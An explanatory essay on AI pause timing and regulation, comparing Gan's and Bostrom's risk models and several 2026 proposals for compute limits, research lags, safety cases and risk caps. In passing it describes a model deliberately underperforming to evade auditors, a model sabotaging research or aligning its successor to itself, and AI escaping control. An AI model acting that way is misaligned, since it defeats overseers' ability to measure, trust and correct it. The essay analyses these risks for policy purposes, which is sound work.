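Some of the risk from AI builds up with time, because a system that might escape control can do so on any day it is running. Each advance adds further risk, because nobody knows how a stronger model will behave until someone has trained it. This second part depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) separate the two parts in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies the same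 accounting to a leading AI company. He calls the two parts state hazard and step hazard, a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

A hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

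Suppose developers take 12 months to move from one level of capability to another, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and step hazards that total 0.12. The total hazard, H, is then 0.24, and the probability of catastrophe is 21%. If they take 24 months and learn nothing about safety in the extra time, the state hazard contributes twice as much to H, the step hazards contribute the same amount, and the probability rises to 30%. If they take six months, it falls to 16%.

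A steady slowdown therefore adds risk unless it leads to some progress in safety. Gan proves this for any constant cut in the share of compute that goes to capability research, if safety research achieves nothing and dangerous models carry some state hazard. The case for such a limit depends on how much protection researchers can produce in the extra time, which nobody has measured. For example, when AI agents repaired known alignment failures, the researchers measured test scores, which nobody knows how to convert into a monthly chance of catastrophe.

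### How compute produces capability, safety and danger

Gan models the takeoff period, from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The company divides its compute, K, between capability research, safety research and customers. Three equations describe what happens:

capability gained per month = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

safety knowledge gained per month = a × σ × y(s)

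hazard per month = (h(F) + k(F) × capability gained per month) × e^(−S)

In the capability equation, x is the share of compute that goes to capability research. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times as much research compute doubles the speed of progress. The term φ(F) measures how productive research is with the company's current AI, and rises tenfold over the takeoff period.

In the equation for safety knowledge, s is the share of compute that goes to safety research, and y(s) measures how much faster researchers learn when that share grows. Returns diminish steeply, so raising the share from its usual 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. Gan fitted σ, the rate of learning at the usual share, to a forecast by the AI Futures Project. The true productivity of safety research relative to that fitted rate, a, is unknown.

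In the hazard equation, h(F) is state hazard, k(F) is step hazard per unit of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

In the main scenario, compute doubles every six months. Without regulation, the company uses half of it for capability research and completes the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Half the rise in capability and three quarters of the cumulative hazard come in the last three months. The monthly hazard rises from about 0.005 at the start to 1.2 at the end, a rate that would give a 70% chance of catastrophe if it held for a month.

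### Restarting with an eighth of the compute

Suppose the company has 100 units of compute and would normally use 50 for capability research. If it stops that research for a year, its compute grows to 400 units. It can then restart with the 50 units it would have used a year earlier, which is now one eighth of its compute instead of half. From then on, its total compute and the compute that capability research needs both double every six months, so an eighth is always enough. At each stage, the company has the same AI models and research compute as it would have had without the pause, so it repeats its original path exactly one year late.

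In effect, the company faces a limit on research compute that falls to zero for a year, returns to its starting level and then rises at the normal rate of 4x a year, so its research compute never catches up to where it would have been without the pause. A compute overhang still builds up, but the company uses it for safety research and serving customers. This works only if chips keep accumulating during the pause, so it suits a limit on how companies use compute better than a cap on chip production.

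It also requires a regulator who can tell safety research from capability research. Gan tested a version of the model in which a fifth of safety compute also advances capability. In that version, a year's pause with extra safety research lowered the probability of catastrophe by 49 percentage points instead of 55.

### The least safety research that a guarantee needs

Gan asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline for development. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three leading companies. The deadline lets each advance come at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake. The government has to make both promises before it knows how productive safety research is.

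Before any safety knowledge, the final model has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to reduce the hazard by that factor, which takes 5.8 halvings. With all compute in safety research and productivity at the fitted value (a = 1), each halving takes 2.9 months. In general:

minimum learning time = ln(2.82 ÷ 0.0492) ÷ (0.0861 × 2.74 × a) = 17.2 ÷ a months

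The original takeoff period of 18 months and the permitted delay of 12 months give researchers 30 months in total. If a is below 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, no policy can keep both promises. At half the fitted productivity (a = 0.5), researchers would need more than 34 months. Moving the pause or reordering the work would not help, because researchers would still have to produce the same knowledge before the final model arrives. In fact, a must be higher than 0.57, because this calculation leaves no compute for developing the final model and ignores step hazard.

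The same reasoning applies to the choice between raising a limit on set dates and raising it when developers meet a safety condition. A hazard ceiling is a safety condition, so the dates slip if safety research goes badly. In Gan's simulations, a company that obeys the ceiling falls up to 12 months behind schedule at the fitted productivity of safety research, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Under a fixed schedule, the dates stay the same, but the risk depends on how productive safety research is.

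A ceiling on monthly hazard can make a catastrophe more likely. If safety research is weak, the company spends years close to the ceiling, and the monthly risks add up. With safety research at a quarter of its fitted productivity, and the underlying hazards set to keep the full-speed risk at 75%, the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe to 95%. With the hazards left unchanged, it raises the probability from 97.9% at full speed to 98.6%. Meeting the deadline as well would not be enough to make the total risk small, because a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly.

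### Learning first, then developing

Gan proposes that the company pause capability development for a year and put all its compute into safety research. It would then repeat its original development path with an eighth of its compute and keep the rest in safety research. This policy meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. That threshold is above the theoretical minimum of 0.57 mainly because step hazard doubles the hazard at the final stage, and offsetting this takes one more halving.

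The policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe if productivity is 0.69, and 2% if it equals the fitted value. At full speed and the fitted productivity, the chance is 75%. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. That figure understates the disruption, because they receive no services for the first 30 months. Most of the five-year value comes later, when the models are better and compute is far more abundant.

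A company would struggle to survive 30 months without customers, because its compute would have to keep growing fourfold a year while it earned nothing from AI services. Investors or a government would have to pay for the chips. Gan assumes compute grows at the same rate whatever the policy. If lost revenue slowed that growth, repeating the original path would take a larger share of compute and leave less for safety.

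Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would greatly reduce the loss from the guarantee. If regulators could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the company could limit its learning to 7.5 months. It would give 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety research and 39% to customers. The loss over five years would fall to 4.1%, although customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years. The risk at the fitted productivity would be 8% instead of 2%, because the company would do only as much safety research as the ceiling required.

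### The best month to start a pause

For a company that resumes its original path after a pause, Gan derives a simple test of when to stop:

hazard saved per month of pause = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the takeoff period, A is 1.386 (equivalent to a 75% probability of catastrophe) and w is 0.00235. With the usual amount of safety research, a month's pause then reduces cumulative hazard by 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117. This reduction shrinks throughout the takeoff period because standing still becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. From month 15.9, a pause increases cumulative hazard.

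This test assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage and that its lessons never go out of date. But researchers may learn more from stronger models, and what they learn from weak ones may not apply later. The table shows how these possibilities change the effect of a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability-research compute to safety. The probability of catastrophe without a pause is 75% in every row.

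| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

The best date for a pause moves far from the start only when both changes are combined, and even then an immediate pause does almost as well. In Gan's scenario, pausing too early does little harm compared with pausing very late.

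A strict ceiling can still require a late pause. Under the assumptions in the last row and a ceiling of 0.15 a month, a pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, too little of what the company learns during the pause still applies to the final models, and after then the company has already broken the ceiling. With the main scenario's ceiling of 0.0492, no 12-month pause of this kind is enough.

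### If the company catches up after the pause

In those calculations, the company restarts at its original pace. If it instead put half of its enlarged compute into capability research as soon as the pause ended, a 12-month pause at the start would delay the end of the takeoff period by only 5.2 months.

In Gan's model, an early pause followed by this catch-up lowers risk even if safety research achieves nothing. The early AI model's state hazard is so low that a 12-month pause adds only 0.028 to cumulative hazard. The company then passes through the dangerous later stages more quickly, which reduces cumulative hazard by 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%.

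A pause removes roughly the same amount of risk whenever it starts, but the wait itself adds more risk as the model gets more dangerous. The two effects are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8. A pause that starts later raises the overall risk, by 7.7 points if it starts at month 15. This threshold applies only if safety research is useless. If research works, somewhat later pauses can still reduce risk.

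This result contradicts the usual worry about overhang, but it depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. An advance then carries the same risk whether developers make it in a week or a year. Gan, citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner, acknowledges that a fast catch-up could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, as the overhang argument assumes.

The following figures use Gan's equations to estimate how much this matters, but they are a new calculation, not Gan's own. Suppose monthly step hazard rises with the square of speed and equals Gan's value at full speed. The catch-up after an early pause then adds about 0.287 to the cumulative step hazard, which outweighs the time saved. If safety research is useless, the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 78%. The pause breaks even if step hazard rises with speed to the power of about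 1.6.

A company that restarts at its original pace avoids this danger because it never moves faster than it would have without the pause. If safety research is productive, the slower restart is also safer in Gan's own scenario, with a 15% chance of catastrophe compared with 20% for a similar pause followed by catch-up. Researchers have longer to learn before the most dangerous stages. If research is useless and step hazard is proportional to speed, the slower restart does slightly worse than no pause, at just under 76%, because the company gains nothing by waiting. Gradual lifting therefore reduces risk if safety research works, and it avoids the extra risk of rushing if speed itself is dangerous.

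### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the danger of AI against the deaths it might prevent, counting only people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and disease, their death rate might fall to that of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these figures, launching superintelligence immediately would increase their average remaining life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

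Waiting is still worthwhile if it makes the launch safe enough to justify the ordinary deaths in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay in years is:

delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁))

Here p is the initial chance that a launch kills everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the formula gives zero or less, launching immediately is best. The table shows some delays calculated from the formula.

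| Yearly fall in launch risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 7.9 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom finds that the best delay is longest when safety progresses at an intermediate rate, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress often makes waiting pointless. He also finds that people should usually wait longer if they care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and launch sooner if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

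Bostrom's advice on timing, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a more detailed model in which the pace of safety work changes. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors and make moderate progress. Once they have the actual system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. For many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years after AGI becomes available but before anyone deploys it widely. In some cases, it is worth reaching AGI sooner to get to the period of rapid safety progress.

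Bostrom also considers a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Researchers begin with seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and consider them equally likely. They run a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another 20%, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. This policy does better than launching on any date chosen in advance, as long as decision-makers act on the results.

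*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also supports an adaptive rule. According to Gan's summary, an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the ways people might learn about a technology's dangers. A regulator using one would not have to predict how the evidence will arrive. This result and Bostrom's tests both support raising a compute limit in response to evidence, but neither shows that regulators would have reliable evidence.

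### Why the models disagree about timing

The disagreement is partly about when a pause would start. Gan's earliest pause begins when AI can do all software engineering, far later than most proposed limits would take effect. Bostrom's late pause begins when AGI exists. Neither model supports a long pause at a much earlier stage, though Gan does not examine one.

The models also differ in when catastrophe can happen, which is why a late pause is very attractive in Bostrom's model but very dangerous in Gan's. In Bostrom's, catastrophe can happen only when someone launches the system. People who wait with a finished AGI face only their usual chance of dying, about 0.2% a month. If that death rate doubles once AGI exists, his best pause is only modestly shorter. In Gan's model, a finished system is dangerous even before launch. At the end of the full-speed path, its state hazard is 0.60 a month,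 so holding it for a month without further safety progress would bring a 45% chance of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, gives some support to Gan's assumption. A developer cannot assume a model is harmless just because it is unreleased. But the attack was not a catastrophe, and it provides little evidence of whether the monthly hazard of an advanced system would be close to 0.60. If developers could securely contain such a system while studying it, Bostrom's late pause would be much more attractive.

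They also disagree about how quickly safety research will improve. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI is available. Gan's main scenario has no such burst. Even in the version where productivity triples, starting late is worthwhile only if early knowledge also loses much of its value. A larger burst might change that result. Evidence is mixed on how much safety research depends on stronger models.

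The harm from delay affects how long the pause should be. At Gan's fitted rate, ordinary safety research reduces the hazard by about 64% a year. With that rate and an initial risk of 75%, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about 3.4 years. The comparison is rough because his formula treats the risk as a single event at launch. Gan allows a pause of just one year because a longer one might let a rival overtake, and leaves rivals' choices and agreements between countries to companion papers.

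How soon Bostrom thinks AGI should arrive also depends on whose interests he counts. He showed in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best if future generations matter too and delay makes their existence more secure. He thinks a major advance against ageing could justify a longer wait even if only people alive today count, because fewer of them would die in the meantime. But he also argues against pausing too early, because people who conclude that a pause was pointless may refuse another one when it would do more good.

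### The judgments behind the numbers

Gan's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. They include an 18-month takeoff, a 75% chance of catastrophe and the one year a rival would need to catch up. Gan chose other inputs for illustration, such as an equal split between state and step hazard at full speed.

The fitted productivity of safety research comes from a single forecast. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of independent safety assessments would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with no growth in compute, and solved for the rate of learning that would produce it. At that rate, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of that rate, so a regulator could not use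 them without a way to measure safety research on the same scale.

Other forecasters think catastrophe is much less likely. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Reruns of the scenario at 25%, 10% and 5% gave exactly the same productivity thresholds because Gan lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk each time, so researchers still had to reduce the final hazard by a factor of 57. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Gan's equations, and the last column shows the threshold if the ceiling stays at 0.0492.

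| Risk at full speed | Ceiling per month in Gan's rerun | Minimum productivity in the rerun | Risk after a year of learning first | Minimum productivity with the original ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 0.57 | 8% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 0.57 | 1.7% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.57 | 0.6% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.57 | 0.3% | 0.11 |

The initial level of risk still matters, even though the thresholds do not change with it. If the initial risk is low, a government can keep the original ceiling with much less productive safety research. The strict policy also achieves less. Customers give up 13% of five-year service value in every row, but the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe by 67 percentage points in the first row and by less than five in the last.

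With a full-speed takeoff of 36 months, the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to 0.50, and the minimum for the policy of learning first falls from 0.69 to 0.59. The cost of learning first rises to 43% of five-year service value, because customers would wait four years for any service.

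## Proposals for raising limits in steps within one country

A government can limit its own AI companies without waiting for other countries to agree. In 2026 several groups proposed ways for the United States to do this. Depending on the proposal, the limit would rise on a set date, at a measured level of capability, after a demonstration of safety, or for as long as the estimated risk stayed low enough.

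The AI Futures Project published four options in August 2026: a pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a nine-month lag on the models used for AI research, and a cap on risk. It would adopt them in order from simplest to hardest, choosing either the minimum shares or the lag. It thinks the government could order a pause with almost no preparation, but that the pause should last only until another rule allows training to resume. During the pause, staff could still make existing models cheaper to run.

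Two more proposals appeared within hours of each other on 30 November. Amodei asked Congress for a law with five parts:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally
- compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with the power to block dangerous models
- independent evaluators embedded in every frontier company
- a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor
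- a brake on progress when capability outruns safety

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and company president Greg Brockman proposed an industry-wide limit on how far AI may surpass people. Neither proposal has become law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and could pass an AI bill, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

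### Limits that rise with the calendar

The smoothest schedule raises a compute limit slightly every day. A limit that grows 4x a year rises by about 0.38% a day, and one that grows 16x a year rises by about 0.76%. Developers can't multiply the size of their training runs overnight, and they know years in advance what the law will allow.

One design uses two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, inspectors watch the training run and can halt it if the model seems too dangerous for the precautions in place. Above the higher one, training requires approval from a large majority of an expert board. A model's total includes compute from any earlier model that it builds on or that wrote some of its training data, so a developer can't avoid the limits by dividing a large run into several small ones.

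The board could also lower both thresholds quickly after a discovery that made training more efficient. If a new method reduced the compute needed for a given capability tenfold, the board would have to cut the thresholds tenfold, which would cancel 20 months of increases at 4x a year. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to keep such methods secret. The schedule also continues even if safety research falls behind, unless somebody has the power to stop it.

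Amodei's waiting period would restrict how companies use a new model, not how much compute they use to train it. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model in research on its next frontier models, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic may also lengthen its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

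By the formula used earlier for the 14-day rule, a 90-day wait would set research back 15 days if the new model made research 20% faster, 45 days if it made research twice as fast, and 81 days if ten times as fast. If each model helped to build the next, the wait would allow at most four models a year.

Once the wait is over, the company can use the new model without restriction, however large an advance it is. A company might also avoid the wait by dividing one big advance into several small ones, because the rule covers only much more capable models. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

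The AI Futures Project's lag works the same way but lasts three to five times as long. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would probably get most models before their developers could use them in research, which would give society more time to respond. The lag would also postpone the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The lag has the most effect when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest one. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should therefore expect the lag to slow progress only slightly.

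Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would remove the exemptions if companies abused them. The government could change the length of the lag at any time, although it could not undo research that a newer model had already done.

### Limits tied to measured capability

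OpenAI's proposal sets no dates for raising its limit on superintelligence. The limit would rise as confidence in safety techniques increased and people's own abilities grew. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who asked developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

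OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower is better, and cutting the loss by 0.1 reduces perplexity by about 10%. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use other evaluations alongside it. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mostly have to show that it could still monitor what its model was doing.

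Perplexity is a weak basis for a legal limit. Pachocki acknowledges that companies calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), he also accepts that it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore have missed most of the jump from GPT-4o to o1. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published. A perplexity score also does not show how capable a model is compared with people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

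UA.News points out that OpenAI does not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The size of each step is also unspecified. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of compute for outside customers (70%) and published safety research (25%), which the government would adjust if capability progress was too fast or needlessly slow. The government would measure capability with something like Epoch AI's index, ideally including some private tests. It would phase in the safety share, starting at about 5% so that companies would do little harm even if they spent all of it on capability. The share would rise to 25% once the arrangement was producing useful safety work without much capability progress.

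Publication is meant to spare auditors from judging what counts as safety research, because a company that did capability research with this compute would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments, making the safety research less relevant to their latest models. The AI Futures Project would let companies keep some pre-approved details secret, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors to approve more exceptions.

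The government could quickly reverse a change in these shares because the company already has the chips. For the same reason, capability research could go from 5% to 50% of compute almost immediately if the government removed the rule all at once, which would be risky. If the government instead doubled the permitted share every three months, the same tenfold increase would take ten months.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set out the Institute for Progress's alternative, which would define in advance the level of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that made automation safer or spread the benefits of existing AI. This is milder than a ban, and its effect would depend on the strength of the incentives.

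Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages, so they focus on preparations that would be worthwhile either way. They put better information first, because much of the evidence about automated research stays inside the companies. Two bills introduced in 2026 would help. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that had shown, without prompting, that they could substantially speed up AI research.

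### When the extra time comes

The AI Futures Project sees a serious flaw in its own minimum shares because most of the time they gain comes while AI is still relatively weak. A slowdown is worth more late in the takeoff period, when rapid progress is more dangerous and researchers can use stronger models to help with alignment and governance. The project's forecasting model suggests that the nine-month lag would allow faster progress than minimum shares at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

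Gan's equation for capability gives a rough estimate of the size of these effects. The table shows a new calculation that applies each rule from the start of Gan's 18-month takeoff period. It keeps Gan's other settings, and the last row includes the expected 5% spillover from safety work.

| Rule | First half of the rise in capability | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 15 months | 3 months | 18 months |
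| 90-day wait | 17 months | 4.5 months | 21.5 months |
| Nine-month lag | 19 months | 6 months | 25 months |
| Minimum shares of 70% and 25% | 24 months | 4 months | 28 months |

Minimum shares delay the end of the takeoff period the most, by ten months, but about nine of those months fall in the first half. By the time the second half begins, growth in the company's total compute has made up for much of the original cut. In Gan's scenario without a limit, the second half accounts for three quarters of the cumulative hazard. Minimum shares lengthen that half by less than a month, while the lag doubles its length. If the government could apply all ten months of delay to the second half, researchers would have about 13 months there instead of three.

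The calculation probably understates the effect of the wait and the lag, because it treats models from before the takeoff period as equal to the one that begins it. It also leaves out any changes the government might make to the shares along the way. Lowering the capability share as models improved would move some of the delay to the second half, but the company would have to accept tighter limits just as its research was becoming most productive.

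Starting minimum shares sooner would not solve this problem. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, an earlier start delays the Automated Coder more and lengthens the takeoff period less. The project's members are confident that strict limits should begin at roughly the Automated Coder, but they disagree about whether to impose them now. Their median estimates for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. All of them would test moderate limits immediately, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%, because inspectors need practice and a government that waits for the milestone might lose interest or recognise it too late.

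### Demonstrations of safety

Company scaling policies were the earliest rules that made further development depend on safety. Under these "if-then commitments", if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the company must put specified safeguards in place before it continues. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves. He conceded that many were vague and poorly justified, but thought research alone could take decades to produce mature risk management. He suggested that critics ask how often companies revised their policies and whether they resolved the questions they had left open.

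Companies can weaken their safety policies when they revise them. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy said the company would stop training past a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

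Anthropic delayed its next model that autumn, though no rule required it to. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger TheZvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to notice if AI can't be built safely, or to stop once it does notice.

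OpenAI has proposed moving the safety test earlier in development. In September 2026, Sam Altman said that companies' existing frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to how they are developed. He wanted developers to write an explicit safety case before each frontier reinforcement-learning run, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will be acceptably safe in particular conditions. The same month, he told the UN Security Council that nobody should train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

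Testing before training matters because a model can be dangerous before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. It is also harder, since developers have to make the case for a model that does not exist yet. They can use evidence from smaller runs, as OpenAI did in August, but some failures appear only in larger models. Smaller steps would make this evidence more relevant, because a model trained with twice the compute of the last one is more likely to resemble it than a model trained with a hundred times as much.

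Under a company policy or OpenAI's current practice, the developer writes the case and decides whether it is good enough. Amodei's proposed law would take that decision away from the developer. An agency such as CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model that exceeded a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but gives no values for the thresholds, so it is impossible to tell how much development the law would stop or how large each permitted step would be.

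An agency could halt a training run or forbid a company from using a model internally, but it would have much less control once other people had copies. A step that ends with a model on a secure cluster is therefore far easier to reverse than one that ends with a public release.

### A cap on estimated risk

The AI Futures Project's favourite option is to limit risk directly. Several independent assessors would have the same access as employees and estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe over a specific future period. The government would require the weighted average of these estimates to stay below a maximum. A company could advance as far and as fast as it liked while its estimated risk remained under the cap.

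This would reward precautions that a limit on compute does not. A company might choose an algorithm that needed ten times as much compute but was easier to understand, or pay for better monitoring. If it caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, withdrawing that model would lower the company's risk more than slowing down would. The company might also write plans for unexpected events, such as a training run that produced a more capable model than anyone had predicted.

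The AI Futures Project gives the example of an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three frontier companies. It would set the actual maximum somewhat higher, because risk would be lower at the start of the takeoff period than at the end. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, which is nearly 14,000 times as high, for an event that could end in human extinction.

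Monthly risks also add up, as they did under Gan's ceiling. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30 months.

The estimates might be poor. Existing outside assessments, such as METR's, give no numerical probability of catastrophe, and nobody can check forecasts of an unprecedented event against past cases. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 5% a month. With equal weights, the average is 1.8%, and the company fails a 1% cap. If the government replaces the most pessimistic assessor with one who says 0.3%, the average falls to about 0.23% and the company passes, even though its models have not changed.

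The AI Futures Project puts the risk cap last because the method needs competent assessors who can resist pressure from companies, and because a bad version could displace simpler rules that are harder to manipulate. A company could also keep its monthly risk low without doing the long-term research that later models will require. Combining the cap with a minimum share of compute for safety research could address this.

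### Gaming, political misuse and foreign competition

Companies have reasons to understate their models' capabilities or risks to a regulator who measures them. TheZvi argues that a company could easily follow the letter of a rule on risk reports while defeating its purpose. He says Anthropic already keeps one framework to comply with a California law and a separate scaling policy that it treats as the real one. He makes the same complaint about compulsory tests. The leading companies already test their models, he says, and the law would need to ensure that a bad result had consequences.

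The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch a model that deliberately underperformed. They could train it further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and use AI to search the company's research for signs that the company had trained the model to hide that ability. But in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to, which casts doubt on this. Before relying on tests to set a limit, a regulator would need to show that the extra training reliably exposed deliberate underperformance.

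Good audits also depend on access. All the AI Futures Project's preferred rules use auditors who can see inside the companies, and Amodei wants the same access for embedded evaluators, modeled on bank supervision. TheZvi thinks the companies' early efforts fall short of employee-like access because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. AI auditors could reduce this conflict between access and secrecy, because they could inspect confidential material, report whether the company had broken a rule, and then have their memory erased.

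Critics also distrust the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Others accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to hold back its competitors. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public. Amodei would also exempt smaller companies, so the direct burden would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

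These worries are a reason to prefer simple rules. If every frontier company must keep capability research below 5% of its compute, an official has little room to punish one company and excuse another, and a false report is relatively easy to expose. Bias in a risk estimate is harder to prove, because the estimate rests on judgment. But simple rules control danger less well, as the minimum shares showed.

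The objection about China is stronger against some of these limits than others. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the US has about ten times as much compute as China, worth one or two years of progress, and that the burden of safety rules is tiny by comparison. This answers the objection well for tests, reports and monitoring, but not for the AI Futures Project's minimum shares. A company that cut capability research from 50% of its compute to 5% would lose its entire tenfold advantage if its Chinese rivals kept using half of their compute for that research.

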